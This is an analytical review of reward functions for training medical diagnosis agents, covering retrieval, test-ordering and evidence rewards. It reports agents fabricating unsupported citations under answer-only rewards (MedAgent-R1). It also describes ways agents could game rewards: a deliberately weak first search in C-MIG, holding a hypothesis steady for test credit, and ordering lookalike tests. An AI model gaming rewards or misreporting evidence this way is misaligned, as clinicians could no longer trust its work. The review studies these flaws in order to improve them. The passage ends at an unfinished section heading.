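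There is no established minimum accuracy for a judge used in training. In one experiment, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made the model worse than it was before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The best judge in Philipp and colleagues' study agreed with the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time, which falls between those two levels.

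## Rewarding the search for evidence

A score for the final diagnosis gives an agent no direct credit for looking anything up, so Zheng and colleagues added rewards for retrieval when they trained Deep-DxSearch. Under their published formula, these rewards can outweigh the one for the diagnosis, and a rollout that ends in the wrong disease can receive three times the reward of one that ends in the right disease. The agent was still more accurate when trained with the retrieval rewards than without them.

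### The agent's five actions

| Action | What the agent writes | What it gets back | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Its analysis so far | Nothing | Required between other actions |
| Look up | Up to ten disease names | Typical symptoms of each, from about 16,000 disease profiles | Once |
| Match | A list of symptoms | Similar patients from about 155,000 records, with their diagnoses | Three times |
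| Search | Up to three free-text queries | Summarized passages from medical papers, Wikipedia or textbooks | Twice |
| Diagnose | Up to five diseases | Nothing, since this ends the rollout | Once |

The match action compares symptoms by meaning. For each symptom in the query, the program finds the closest symptom in each stored record, then ranks the records by the average of these similarities. Symptoms that only the stored patient had don't lower the average. Each retrieved record includes that patient's diagnosis, so a successful match gives the agent the right answer, usually along with several wrong ones.

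### The reward terms

Zheng and colleagues combine five elements:

- The format gate sets the total reward to 0 if the output breaks the required structure, for instance by omitting the diagnosis or making a fourth match query.
- The matching term gives 0.5 if any retrieved patient has the reference diagnosis, and subtracts 0.1 for each match query, up to 0.3. One successful query therefore earns 0.4, and three failed ones earn −0.3.
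- The diversity factor applies when the agent makes several match queries. If two consecutive queries differ in fewer than two symptoms, the matching and diagnosis terms both become 0.
- The search term is the cube root of the share of the reference's tokens that appear among the diseases in the agent's searches.
- The diagnosis term is the word-similarity score (0.2 + 0.6 × similarity) plus the matching term.

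The cube root raises the scores of weak searches. Matching one token in eight earns 0.5. If the reference is "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and the program counts whole words, matching only "type" earns 0.63. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the search term in the reward also depends on the diseases the agent asked about and not on what the search found, so it is closer to a reward for an early guess than to one for finding useful literature.

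In the final stage of training, the search and matching terms each have a weight of 0.3 and the diagnosis term has 0.4. The matching term enters twice, once by itself and once inside the diagnosis term. Written out, the total is:

total = 0.08 + 0.24 × similarity + 0.7 × matching + 0.3 × search relevance

The program applies the format gate and the diversity factor, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

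Going from a completely wrong diagnosis to a perfect one adds 0.24 to this total, as does naming half of the words in the reference diagnosis in a search. Finding a patient with the reference diagnosis adds 0.35.

These formulas come from the paper, and the *Deep-DxSearch* README gives no weights to check them against. A developer who wants to reuse the reward should first check in the code whether the matching term enters twice.

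### Two rollouts for one patient

Suppose the reference diagnosis is "type 2 diabetes mellitus". In one rollout, the agent finds a similar patient with that diagnosis, searches for "diabetes mellitus", and then answers "type 1 diabetes mellitus". In another, the agent makes one match query, which fails, and runs no relevant search, but gives the right diagnosis.

| Part of the total | Wrong type, successful match | Right type, failed match |
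|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Similarity | 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18 | 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 |
| Matching | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07 |
| Search | 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.24 | 0 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.25 |

If two of four rollouts go the first way and two the second, GRPO gives the rollouts with wrong answers an advantage of +1 and those with right answers −1. Since the whole rollout shares one advantage, training reinforces the good match query but also makes "type 1" more likely as the answer for this patient.

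Even a diagnosis that shares no word with the reference receives a reward of 0.36 with one successful match and no relevant search, more than the 0.32 for the right diagnosis with no retrieval. The formula also encourages guessing with match queries. Each extra query lowers the reward by 0.07 and the first success adds 0.35, so until one succeeds, another attempt raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above 20%.

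The problem arises only when the rollouts differ in their retrieval. If all four find a matching patient with the same number of queries, the matching term is the same for each, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the average, so the diagnosis counts for more. But while an agent is still learning to search, its rollouts will often differ.

One remedy would be to reward retrieval only when the diagnosis is right. The wrong answer above would then lose its 0.52 for matching and searching. But good retrieval would receive no reward on hard cases where every rollout fails, and those are the cases where a retrieval reward is most needed. A gentler option is to cap the retrieval rewards below the difference in reward between a right and a wrong diagnosis.

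### Training in stages

Zheng and colleagues first tried training on all the rewards together. Whatever weights they chose, the agent improved on one reward and tended to ignore the others. They then trained in four stages. In the first three, they gave the search, matching and diagnosis terms in turn a weight of 0.9, and the other two terms 0.05 each. In the fourth, they used the weights above.

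Because the diagnosis term contains the matching term, the third stage rewards matching just as heavily as the second. Its total works out to:

total = 0.18 + 0.54 × similarity + 0.95 × matching + 0.05 × search relevance

The rollout that diagnoses the wrong type of diabetes scores just over 1 here, and correcting its answer to type 2 would raise the score to 1.14. The program clips both scores to 1, so the right and wrong answers would earn the same reward in the stage meant to teach the right diagnosis.

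Zheng and colleagues report that the matching stage improved the "final answer score" more than the diagnosis stage did, and they take this as evidence that guiding the process matters. That seems plausible, but if the score is the diagnosis term, some of the improvement comes from better matching raising that term even when the answers stay the same.

### The evidence that retrieval rewards help

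The best reply to the two-rollout example is that the retrieval rewards raised accuracy. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the agent's first diagnosis by 6.6 percentage points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. The first version of the paper reported larger losses, and the *Deep-DxSearch* project page still lists 17% and 22%. The main agent in the first version used a smaller base model, which may explain part of the difference.

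The benefit is larger for rare diseases, which makes sense because a model is less likely to remember a disease that few texts describe, so a record of someone who had it is more useful. When Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the retrieval system one after another, removing the patient records lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on common diseases and 17.5 on rare ones, while removing the disease profiles lowered it by less than 2. Access to the records isn't enough, though. The retrieval system raised GPT-4o's accuracy on common diseases by only about 5 points, to 24.0%, well below the trained agent's.

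The retrieval rewards also seem to have made the agent more flexible. With a reward for the diagnosis alone, it settled into a fixed routine of guessing, looking up the disease, matching patients and answering. With the full reward, the number of different action sequences on common diseases rose from 22 to 37.

However, the ablation removed the format reward together with the matching and search terms, so it can't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show that these weights are good. An agent could learn to search well because of the matching term and still lose some accuracy because the term counts twice. Testing this would require training an agent with the matching term counted once.

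Zheng and colleagues also measured hit@20, the share of cases in which at least one of the top 20 retrieved patients has the reference diagnosis. It rose from 25.8% to 60.4% during training, while the agent trained without retrieval rewards improved only slightly. Hit@20 is nearly the same as the condition for earning the 0.5, so the gain mostly shows that the agent learned to meet that condition.

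Some hits also happen by chance. If 3% of the stored patients have a disease, 20 records picked at random will include at least one of them 46% of the time. For a disease found in one record out of 5,000, the chance is 0.4%. A hit is therefore much weaker evidence of a good query when the disease is common.

Two other measurements are less directly tied to the reward. When the retrieved material contained the right diagnosis along with competing ones, the agent ranked the right one in its top five 71.1% of the time after training, up from 38.7%, while the agent trained only on diagnoses reached 45.0%. When the retrieval system returned irrelevant material, top-five accuracy rose by nearly 10 points during training, compared with about 5 for the other agent. So the agent became better at choosing among retrieved diagnoses as well as at retrieving them.

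### Other admissions of the same patient

The match action could also succeed by finding another admission of the same patient. The MIMIC-IV data contain 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, or about 2.3 per patient. Zheng and colleagues split the cases between the diagnosis task and the searchable database by case quality, and they don't describe any step that keeps one patient's stays together. A test patient's other admissions could therefore be in the database, with the diagnosis included.

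Test patients with more than one hospital stay could often have another stay in the searchable database. Of the cases that passed the quality filter, 86% of those with common diseases and 77% of those with rare diseases went into the database. If the division were random, a test patient's other stay would have roughly that chance of being searchable, provided it also passed the filter. The code repository includes a MIMIC-IV matching file with "filtered" in its name, but the *Deep-DxSearch* README doesn't describe what the filter removes.

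Doctors can read a patient's old notes, so letting the agent retrieve earlier stays isn't necessarily a problem. But the database may also contain later stays, and accuracy on returning patients is a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones. During training, the agent would also earn the 0.5 reward for retrieving the patient's own record, which would teach it little about recognizing the disease in other patients.

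Published case reports have a similar weakness. PMC-Patients contains 250,294 patient profiles from about 167,000 articles, which means many articles describe more than one patient. If a report covers two sisters with the same inherited disease, one sister could be a test case and the other a record in the database.

Zheng and colleagues examined a related problem by removing stored cases that closely resembled the test case. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right on two of the rare-disease test sets.

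| Similarity above which records are removed | Share of database left | RareBench | MIMIC-IV rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 71.4% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 99.2% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| 0.90 | 98.8% | 64.3% | 33.0% |
| 0.80 | 90.9% | 60.2% | 29.5% |

The paper describes the effect of the 0.90 cutoff as negligible. This is fair for common diseases, since accuracy on MIMIC-IV fell only from 31.0% to 30.9%. But accuracy on RareBench fell by 7 points when only 1.2% of the database's records were removed. With another embedding model, removing 0.2% of the records lowered accuracy by 4 points. Much of the agent's advantage on RareBench seems to depend on a few very similar cases in the database.

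The smaller drop on MIMIC-IV is reassuring, but repeat admissions could still be a problem. A woman with lupus might be admitted with kidney trouble one year and chest pain the next, and a filter based on symptoms would miss that both stays are hers. The filter can also remove similar cases from different patients, which the match action is meant to find. A cleaner design would assign all of a patient's stays to training, testing or the database together, and do the same with all the case reports from one article.

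### Rewarding documents by how much they help

The matching term gives the same reward whether a retrieved record is informative or merely has the right label. In *C-MIG*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to reward documents for how much they help. They give a second language model, kept frozen during training, the patient's description with and without the retrieved material, and measure how much the material raises the probability that model assigns to the reference diagnosis.

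Suppose the frozen model gives each token of "aortic dissection" a probability of 0.1 when its input describes the man with chest pain, and 0.4 when a retrieved document is added. The information gain is the average increase in the tokens' log-probability, here ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39. A document can receive credit without containing the disease name if it makes the name more likely.

Miao and colleagues compared this reward with simpler ones, using a 3-billion-parameter agent. The document hit rate measures how often the retrieved documents contain the exact reference diagnosis.

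| Reward, in addition to the final diagnosis | Document hit rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Search-R1) | 40.3% | 51.3% |
| Summary of the documents contains the diagnosis (AutoRefine) | 31.2% | 48.0% |
| AutoRefine, plus a reward if the query contains the diagnosis | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| AutoRefine, plus a reward if a document contains the diagnosis | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| Information gain from documents and summaries (C-MIG) | 50.8% | 55.8% |

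The rewards in the third and fourth rows resemble Deep-DxSearch's search and matching terms. Both methods improved on AutoRefine, which they extend, but they were barely more accurate than Search-R1, despite a hit rate 11 points higher. C-MIG had slightly fewer hits but was 4 points more accurate. For this agent at least, finding the diagnosis in the documents more often did little to improve accuracy.

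C-MIG also rewards good summaries, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring documents differently, but an ablation does. Averaged over four benchmarks, the agent scored 20.8 with the reward for documents containing the diagnosis and 23.6 with the information-gain reward for documents and no reward for summaries. (These scores average exact matches with a measure of closeness in the ICD-10 tree.) With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the reward for documents containing the diagnosis did better than Search-R1, 25.7 to 23.3, and C-MIG reached 27.1.

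The formula for documents compares each search's gain with the previous search's gain and rewards only an increase. If the first search raises the log-probability by 1.0 and the second by another 1.0, the reward is 0. If the first raises it by 0.1 and the second by 1.9, the reward is high, although the total gain is the same. An agent that finds the decisive document in its first search and stops gets no reward from this term. Miao and colleagues cancel the reward when the first search doesn't help at all, to discourage deliberately useless first searches, but an agent could still get the reward by making its first search deliberately weak.

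The frozen model doesn't seem to need much medical knowledge. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter scorer with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the overall score only from 24.7 to 25.2, and a medical model of that larger size did no better. Using the agent itself as the scorer lowered the overall score to 21.3, probably because the agent's probabilities shift as it learns. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still reproduce the frozen model's clinical blind spots.

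### Whether the evidence is true

None of these rewards checks whether the retrieved evidence is correct. Deep-DxSearch's matching term compares two recorded diagnoses, and both can be wrong in the same way. If a hospital tends to wrongly diagnose pneumonia in confused older patients, its database will contain other such patients with the same wrong diagnosis. The agent then earns 0.5 for retrieving one of these cases, and more for giving that diagnosis itself.

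The agent's description of the patient can also become inaccurate. Its instructions suggest adding symptoms that are common in a suspected disease or that might appear at an earlier or later stage. This can help when a record is incomplete. But an agent that suspects lupus can also describe a typical lupus patient, get lupus records back, and treat them as evidence that its own patient has lupus.

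In a similar published rollout, a 58-year-old man has double vision, a drooping eyelid, numbness and increasing muscle weakness, and his recorded diagnosis is lupus. The agent's second match query includes eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis, although the instructions allow only symptoms in the query. Nobody had diagnosed the man with this disease; the agent found it in another patient's record. One of the returned records is from a lupus patient who shared the man's fatigue, weight loss and protein in the urine, but not his eye or nerve problems. The matching term counts this retrieval as a full success. The agent then lists lupus second, after dermatomyositis.

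### Whether the agent uses what it finds

An agent can also retrieve good evidence but still answer from memory. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this in an agent that answers medical questions and summarizes its evidence, with a citation for each claim. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if the cited passage didn't support it.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
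|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent more accurate but nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends the right heart drug but claims it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A clinician who checked only the recommendation would miss the error and might monitor the patient less closely.

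They give a correct answer a reward of 1 only if a separate model finds that every claim in the summary follows from a passage the claim cites. If any claim fails, the agent loses that reward and also receives a penalty. They check each claim because an average score could stay high even if one claim was invented. They also penalize the number of retrieval calls, since an agent could otherwise keep retrieving and citing passages until one happened to fit.

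This is a better test of honest citation than anything in Deep-DxSearch's reward, and it didn't reduce accuracy. But it checks the written summary, which may differ from what led the agent to its answer. The agent could choose a diagnosis from memory and then write only claims that its passages support. One could test for this by removing the retrieved passages and asking for the diagnosis again. If the answer rarely changes, the agent probably isn't relying on them.

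### Whether the agent looks for evidence against its favorite

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for examining the same evidence as experts. The agent judges how strongly research links a gene to a disease. It decides which articles to check for which kinds of laboratory evidence, and specialized agents do the checking. The reward uses F1 to compare these decisions with those in expert records.

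They cube this score, whereas Deep-DxSearch takes a cube root. An overlap of one half becomes 0.125 instead of 0.79, so the agent gets little credit until it chooses most of the right checks. When rewarded only for its final judgment, the agent was right 73.2% of the time and its choices had an F1 of 0.39. Adding the reward for choosing evidence raised these to 75.0% and 0.52. The gain in accuracy is only about 4 of 220 test cases and could be chance, but the choice of evidence clearly improved. The method depends on records of what experts looked at and found relevant, which most diagnostic datasets lack.

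Such records could include evidence that an expert checked in order to rule something out. Deep-DxSearch's reward does not credit searches made for this purpose. Suppose the agent suspects that the man with chest pain has a torn aorta, and it searches for "heart attack with a normal electrocardiogram" to see whether it can rule out a heart attack. The query earns nothing because it shares no word with "acute aortic dissection". Searching for "aortic dissection" earns nearly the full amount, even if the agent reads only what supports its first idea. The agent is therefore rewarded for seeking confirmation when its first idea is right, and it may learn to do the same when its first idea is wrong.

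Information gain is somewhat better here, because a document that makes a heart attack less likely can raise the frozen model's probability for dissection. Hsu and colleagues instead credit a useful test only if the agent's own leading diagnosis doesn't then move further from the reference on a medical knowledge graph. With this rule, 4.6% of tests led the agent away from the reference, compared with 15.2% when the reward measured only overlap with the recorded tests. But this rule too rewards movement toward the recorded answer, and it gives full credit to an agent that never questions a correct first guess.

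Zheng and colleagues' test with irrelevant material comes closest to measuring how well an agent resists bad evidence, but irrelevant records are fairly easy to ignore. A harder test would return convincing records of a competing disease, along with one finding that rules it out, and count how often the agent uses that finding to reject the disease.

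## Rewarding questions and tests

A literature search doesn't burden the patient, but a test costs money, takes time, and can hurt. A reward for ordering tests therefore has to reflect which tests were worth doing, but hospital records don't contain that information. Developers use four substitutes for it, often in combination.

| What the reward measures | A test scores well if | Main weakness |
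|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the record | The patient's own doctors ordered it | Copies their habits and omissions |
| Cost | It is cheap and painless | The cheapest work-up has no tests |
| Reduction of uncertainty | It makes the probabilities of the possible diseases more definite | Can reward a test that changes no decision |
| Effect on the next differential diagnosis | The agent's leading diagnosis is no worse afterwards | Depends on how well the agent reads the result |

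### DiagAgent's reward

Qiu and colleagues use agreement with the record. DiagAgent's total reward is:

reward = diagnosis + 0.5 × test F1 + turn bonus

The diagnosis term is 1 if the model judge accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Test F1 is the F1 score between the agent's list of tests and the reference list, with a language model deciding which names match. The turn bonus is 0.1 if the agent finishes within 12 turns.

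A rollout with the right diagnosis and a test F1 of 0.2 earns a reward of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. One with the wrong diagnosis and an F1 of 0.9 earns 0 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. A wrong diagnosis earns at most 0.6, and a right one within the turn limit earns at least 1.1, so good test choices can't make up for a wrong diagnosis as they can in Deep-DxSearch.

However, when every rollout gets the same score for its diagnosis, the test term determines which rollouts GRPO reinforces. On hard cases where all five diagnoses are wrong, GRPO reinforces the rollouts whose tests best match the reference list, including their wrong diagnoses.

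The turn bonus probably has little effect. It is the same after two turns as after twelve, and the trained agents average five to seven turns, so nearly every rollout should receive it.

Qiu and colleagues build the reference list from the tests recorded the day before admission. DeepSeek-V3 picks those most informative about the final diagnosis and drops routine ones, leaving about five per case in the MIMIC-IV test set. This removes some unnecessary tests, but because the selection depends on the final diagnosis, it may also remove a test that sensibly ruled out another disease. Nor can the list include a decisive test that doctors ordered later in the stay.

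### What the test term added

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the test term raised F1 from 32.76% to 46.86%, but diagnostic accuracy only from 59.41% to 60.78%, according to the paper's text. The figures below come from the paper's results table, which differs slightly.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average turns | Test F1 | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.98 | 39.70% | 45.33% |
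| Reinforcement learning, without the test term | 4.46 | 32.75% | 60.40% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the test term | 5.45 | 43.90% | 61.47% |

The agent ordered about one more test per case and chose tests closer to the reference list, but its diagnostic accuracy rose by only about one point in both versions, well within the uncertainty. The larger gain for the 14-billion-parameter model is more encouraging.

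The fine-tuned agent matched the reference tests better than the agent trained only on diagnoses, but its accuracy was 15 points lower. Although its unfamiliarity with the simulator may explain some of that gap, the result still suggests that a high F1 is weak evidence of good diagnosis.

### How a better work-up can score lower

Suppose the reference list for the man with the torn aorta has five tests: an electrocardiogram, a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), a blood count, a chest X-ray and a CT scan. All the rollouts below finish within 12 turns.

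| Tests ordered | Final diagnosis | Test F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Dissection | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| All except the CT scan | Dissection, as a guess | 0.89 | 1.54 |
| Electrocardiogram and CT scan | Dissection | 0.57 | 1.39 |
| Electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound that shows the tear | Dissection | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| All except the CT scan | Heart attack | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The agent that goes straight from the electrocardiogram to the CT scan has probably done the best work-up, since minutes matter in a dissection. But it receives a lower reward than the agent that guesses without ordering the scan. If the four correct rollouts formed one group, GRPO would make the guess more likely and the quick work-up less likely.

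F1 gives every test on the list equal weight, and the list reflects what one team ordered, including tests ordered out of habit or without need. Unnecessary testing is common in intensive care, where many of the MIMIC-IV patients were treated. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018) notes that medical reviews had raised concerns about doctors ordering too many laboratory tests there.

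Hsu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agreement with the record is a poor measure of test choice. On their 300 difficult cases, OpenAI's o3-mini had a test F1 of 0.50 and their own fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had 0.51. A clinician then reviewed the work-ups for 100 of these cases without knowing which model had produced them, and judged 48.3% of o3-mini's tests appropriate and 35.8% redundant, compared with 66.5% and 18.4% for the fine-tuned model. The difference is large for two models with almost the same F1, although only one clinician reviewed the work-ups.

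Imitating doctors' orders can help because they contain a lot of medical knowledge and are free to use. An agent that starts out ordering almost nothing, as the small prompted models did, can learn from them what a normal work-up looks like. Imitation is less useful once the agent has learned that.

### What one test is worth

A test is worth ordering if its result could improve the diagnosis enough to justify the price. For example, suppose the man with chest pain has either a heart attack (70% probability) or a dissection (30%), and that a right diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without further tests, the best answer is "heart attack", which earns 0.70 on average.

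Suppose a CT scan is positive in 95% of patients with a dissection and in 5% of patients with a heart attack (these figures are invented). There are four possible outcomes:

- Dissection and a positive scan: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285
- Dissection and a negative scan: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015
- Heart attack and a positive scan: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- Heart attack and a negative scan: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

After a positive scan, the probability of dissection is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) = 89%, so the agent should answer "dissection". After a negative scan, it is about 2%, so the agent should answer "heart attack". With the scan, the agent is right with probability 0.285 + 0.665 = 0.95, compared with 0.70 without it. The agent should order the scan if the penalty for doing so, on the same scale as the reward, is below the difference, 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

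The table compares this scan with two weaker tests. The last column shows the average reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy starts at 0.88 bits.

| Test | Positive if dissection | Positive if heart attack | Chance of a right diagnosis | Value of the test | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.62 bits |
| Chest X-ray | 60% | 15% | 77.5% | 0.075 | 0.14 bits |
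| Blood test | 40% | 20% | 70% | 0 | 0.03 bits |

The blood test reduces uncertainty somewhat but has no value here, because it can't change the answer. Even after a positive result, the probability of dissection is only 46%, so the answer is still "heart attack". A reward for reducing uncertainty would still give the agent some credit for ordering the test. If all three tests were in the record, a reward based on F1 would give equal credit for each.

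But a test that is worth nothing alone may be valuable when combined with another. The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although missing a dissection is probably worse. And it requires probabilities that nobody knows exactly for a real patient. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use model-based experimental design to apply this kind of reasoning when the agent chooses a test, rather than as a reward in training.

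### Estimating a test's value from rollouts

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, estimate the value of a test by trying the alternatives. They cite Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 work for the idea that clinicians weigh a test's diagnostic value against its price, which an outcome reward ignores. Their method works as follows:

1. At each point in a rollout, the program samples several possible next actions from the agent. If these are nearly all the same, it usually moves on.
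2. Where the agent hesitates, the program takes the most frequent alternatives and continues the case several times from each, for a limited number of steps. It reuses existing rollouts where it can.
3. It scores each continuation as 1 for a right diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one, minus charges for the number of tests, their total price and any requests for unavailable tests.
4. The action the agent took earns its own average score minus the average over the alternatives.

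Suppose the agent can order a CT scan, order a troponin test or diagnose immediately, and the continuations after these choices score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on average. The reward for each choice is its average score minus the mean of the three, 0.5, so the scan gets +0.3, the troponin test 0 and the immediate diagnosis −0.3.

Peng and colleagues report higher accuracy with fewer and cheaper tests on MIMIC-IV and two outside datasets. This approach seems closest to the calculation above, and it needs no list of correct tests. But its reward measures how much a test helps the current agent, so a CT scan looks useless until the agent learns to interpret the report. A test that the agent never considers also can't earn a reward. Penalizing unavailable tests brings back some imitation, because these are tests that the original doctors didn't order.

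### Cost and discomfort

Test costs were part of medical reinforcement learning before language-model agents. The 2018 paper on intensive care combined the expected information from a laboratory test with its cost. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) chose laboratory panels one at a time for three tasks, including diagnosing acute kidney injury. It cut testing costs by up to 85% while keeping accuracy at or near the best available.

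Language models also seem able to spend less on tests while diagnosing about as well. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding a cost term made the average cost per patient much lower and left diagnostic performance similar. The agent still ordered suitable tests, most often an ultrasound for a suspected inflamed gallbladder and a CT scan for appendicitis. These are common abdominal conditions with well-established tests, so saving money on an obscure illness may be harder.

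Gao and colleagues include discomfort as well as money in MedExAgent's reward:

reward = diagnosis + a × test match − b × cost of unnecessary tests

The weights a and b set the importance of the last two terms. The diagnosis term is the Jaccard overlap between the conditions in the agent's answer and those in the reference, so naming only one of two reference conditions earns 0.5. The test match compares the names and settings of the tests the agent orders with those in the reference work-up, counting each repeat as a separate test. If the work-up has one blood count and one CT scan, an agent that orders the blood count twice and the scan once has a name overlap of 2/3.

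For the cost term, each test has a price level from 1 to 3, based on US Medicare fees, and a discomfort level from 1 to 3. External examinations and X-rays have a discomfort level of 1, blood draws and standard endoscopy 2, and biopsies and catheterization 3. The program adds the two levels for every unnecessary test and divides the sum by 6.

With these levels, the penalty is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5 for a cheap, unnecessary blood test and (3 + 3) / 6 = 1 for an expensive, unnecessary biopsy. Two unnecessary blood tests are therefore penalized as much as one unnecessary biopsy, though few patients would consider them equally bad. The discomfort scale measures how invasive a procedure is, so it doesn't count radiation from an X-ray or the wait for results.

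The design suggests that a test counts as "unnecessary" if it is missing from the reference work-up. If so, the agent is not penalized for ordering a painful and pointless biopsy that the original doctors also ordered. Questions to the patient carry no penalty and earn no direct reward, so the agent learns which ones to ask only through their effect on the rest of the rollout.

A reward may not need a cost term for an agent to avoid expensive work-ups. Hsu and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning with a reward that did not include prices. On 100 difficult cases, the agent ordered tests worth about $1,011 per case at Medicare prices and diagnosed 70% correctly, compared with $1,162 and 62% for o3-mini. Its untrained base model ordered only $841 worth per case because it stopped earlier, but diagnosed only 46% correctly.

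### Crediting a test by the next diagnosis

In the reinforcement-learning version of MedAction, the agent states its leading diagnosis after each result. Hsu and colleagues credit a documented test only if this diagnosis then moves no farther from the reference in a medical knowledge graph called PrimeKG. The test score is then:

test score = credited tests / all different tests that are ordered or documented

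The total reward is 1 for a right diagnosis, plus a test score of up to 0.4 and up to 0.1 for a readable format, minus a small penalty for repeated tests. As with DiagAgent, a wrong diagnosis can't outscore a right one in a readable format.

Suppose the case report for the man with the torn aorta documents the same five tests as before. An agent that orders only the electrocardiogram and the CT scan, without moving away from the right diagnosis, gets a test score of 2/5 = 0.4. This is the maximum, so ordering the other three tests as well would not raise it. If the electrocardiogram leads the agent from "heart attack" to a diagnosis farther from dissection, only the scan counts and the score falls to 0.2.

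A test that isn't documented earns no credit and has no explicit penalty, but it enlarges the denominator. If the agent also orders the heart ultrasound, its score falls from 2/5 to 2/6, or 0.33, and it uses one of its eight turns. The reward still encourages the agent to imitate the documented tests, though less strongly than DiagAgent's reward does.

Hsu and colleagues compared this reward with plain Jaccard overlap and with no test reward, using a 27-billion-parameter model.

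| Test reward | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, difficult cases | Tests followed by a worse leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | Not reported |
| Jaccard overlap with documented tests | 75% | 73% | 15.2% |
| Overlap, only if the diagnosis gets no worse | 77% | 73% | 4.6% |

Rewarding tests clearly helped, even when the reward was based only on overlap. The extra condition made little difference to accuracy, but it made moves to a worse hypothesis much rarer, partly because training directly rewarded avoiding them.

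The share of tests followed by a better hypothesis hardly changed, at 34.7% with plain overlap and 35.1% with the condition, but the share followed by no change in distance rose from about 50% to 60%. The agent may therefore have learned to keep its hypothesis more than to interpret results better. An agent that gives "heart attack" as its hypothesis after every test stays at the same distance from the reference and gets credit for each documented test, although it loses the reward for the diagnosis. Hsu and colleagues considered requiring a strict improvement, but this would penalize an agent whose hypothesis was already correct at the start and could encourage needless changes to the hypothesis.

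A sensible test can also lead to a worse hypothesis by chance. In the two-disease example, the chest X-ray is falsely positive in 15% of patients with a heart attack. An agent that then switches to dissection loses credit for the X-ray, even though ordering it was reasonable and switching was correct given the evidence. Over many rollouts, a good test should still earn credit more often than a bad one.

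Hsu and colleagues also found that when they gave partial credit for tests resembling the documented ones, the agent learned to order tests that had similar descriptions but answered different clinical questions. Without a small bonus for varied actions, it tended to order the same common panels for every patient.

### Weighting the decisive facts

In *Learning What Matters*, Li, Shung and Stadie reward the agent for the findings its work-up uncovers, whichever test or question produced them. Before training, a language model breaks each patient's record into single facts and weights each by its importance for establishing the reference diagnosis: 0 for irrelevant facts, 1 for supportive but non-specific ones, 2 for significant ones and 3 for decisive ones. The method, called SIFT, then calculates criticality recall, the total weight of the facts the agent found divided by the total weight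 of all the facts in the record.

Suppose the facts about the man with chest pain, with their points in parentheses, are the tear on the CT scan (3), the sudden tearing pain (2), a widened shadow around the aorta on the X-ray (2), an electrocardiogram without signs of a heart attack (1) and mild anemia (0). An agent that asks how the pain began and orders the electrocardiogram and CT scan recovers 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. One that orders the electrocardiogram, X-ray and blood count recovers 3 of 8, or 0.38. Under SIFT, a good question can earn as much as a significant test result, since asking how the pain began and ordering the X-ray each recover 2 points.

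With "correct" equal to 1 or 0, the full reward is:

reward = (α × recall + β) × correct + η × recall − λ × steps / step limit

The β term rewards a right diagnosis even if the agent found little evidence, and the η term rewards good evidence even if the diagnosis is wrong. The last term discourages long work-ups. If a developer sets β higher than η + λ, every right diagnosis outscores every wrong one.

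SIFT raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, from 37.8% to 42.4% on 81 rare-disease cases and from 56.8% to 61.3% on 75 common abdominal cases. A smaller Qwen model gained about as much. Each gain is only three to five cases, and the comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from weighting facts rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

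Li and colleagues also found that recovering highly critical evidence predicted a correct diagnosis, while the total amount of evidence did not. This supports the idea behind SIFT but isn't very surprising, because the model that rates the facts is given the reference diagnosis. A decisive fact such as "CT shows a tear in the aorta" is nearly the diagnosis itself. Facts that rule out other diseases may also get low weights, although an agent avoids premature closure by looking for them.

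Better evidence is of limited help if the agent can't interpret it. GPT-5.1 correctly diagnosed only 54.3% of the rare-disease cases even when it had the full record from the start.

### Deciding when to stop

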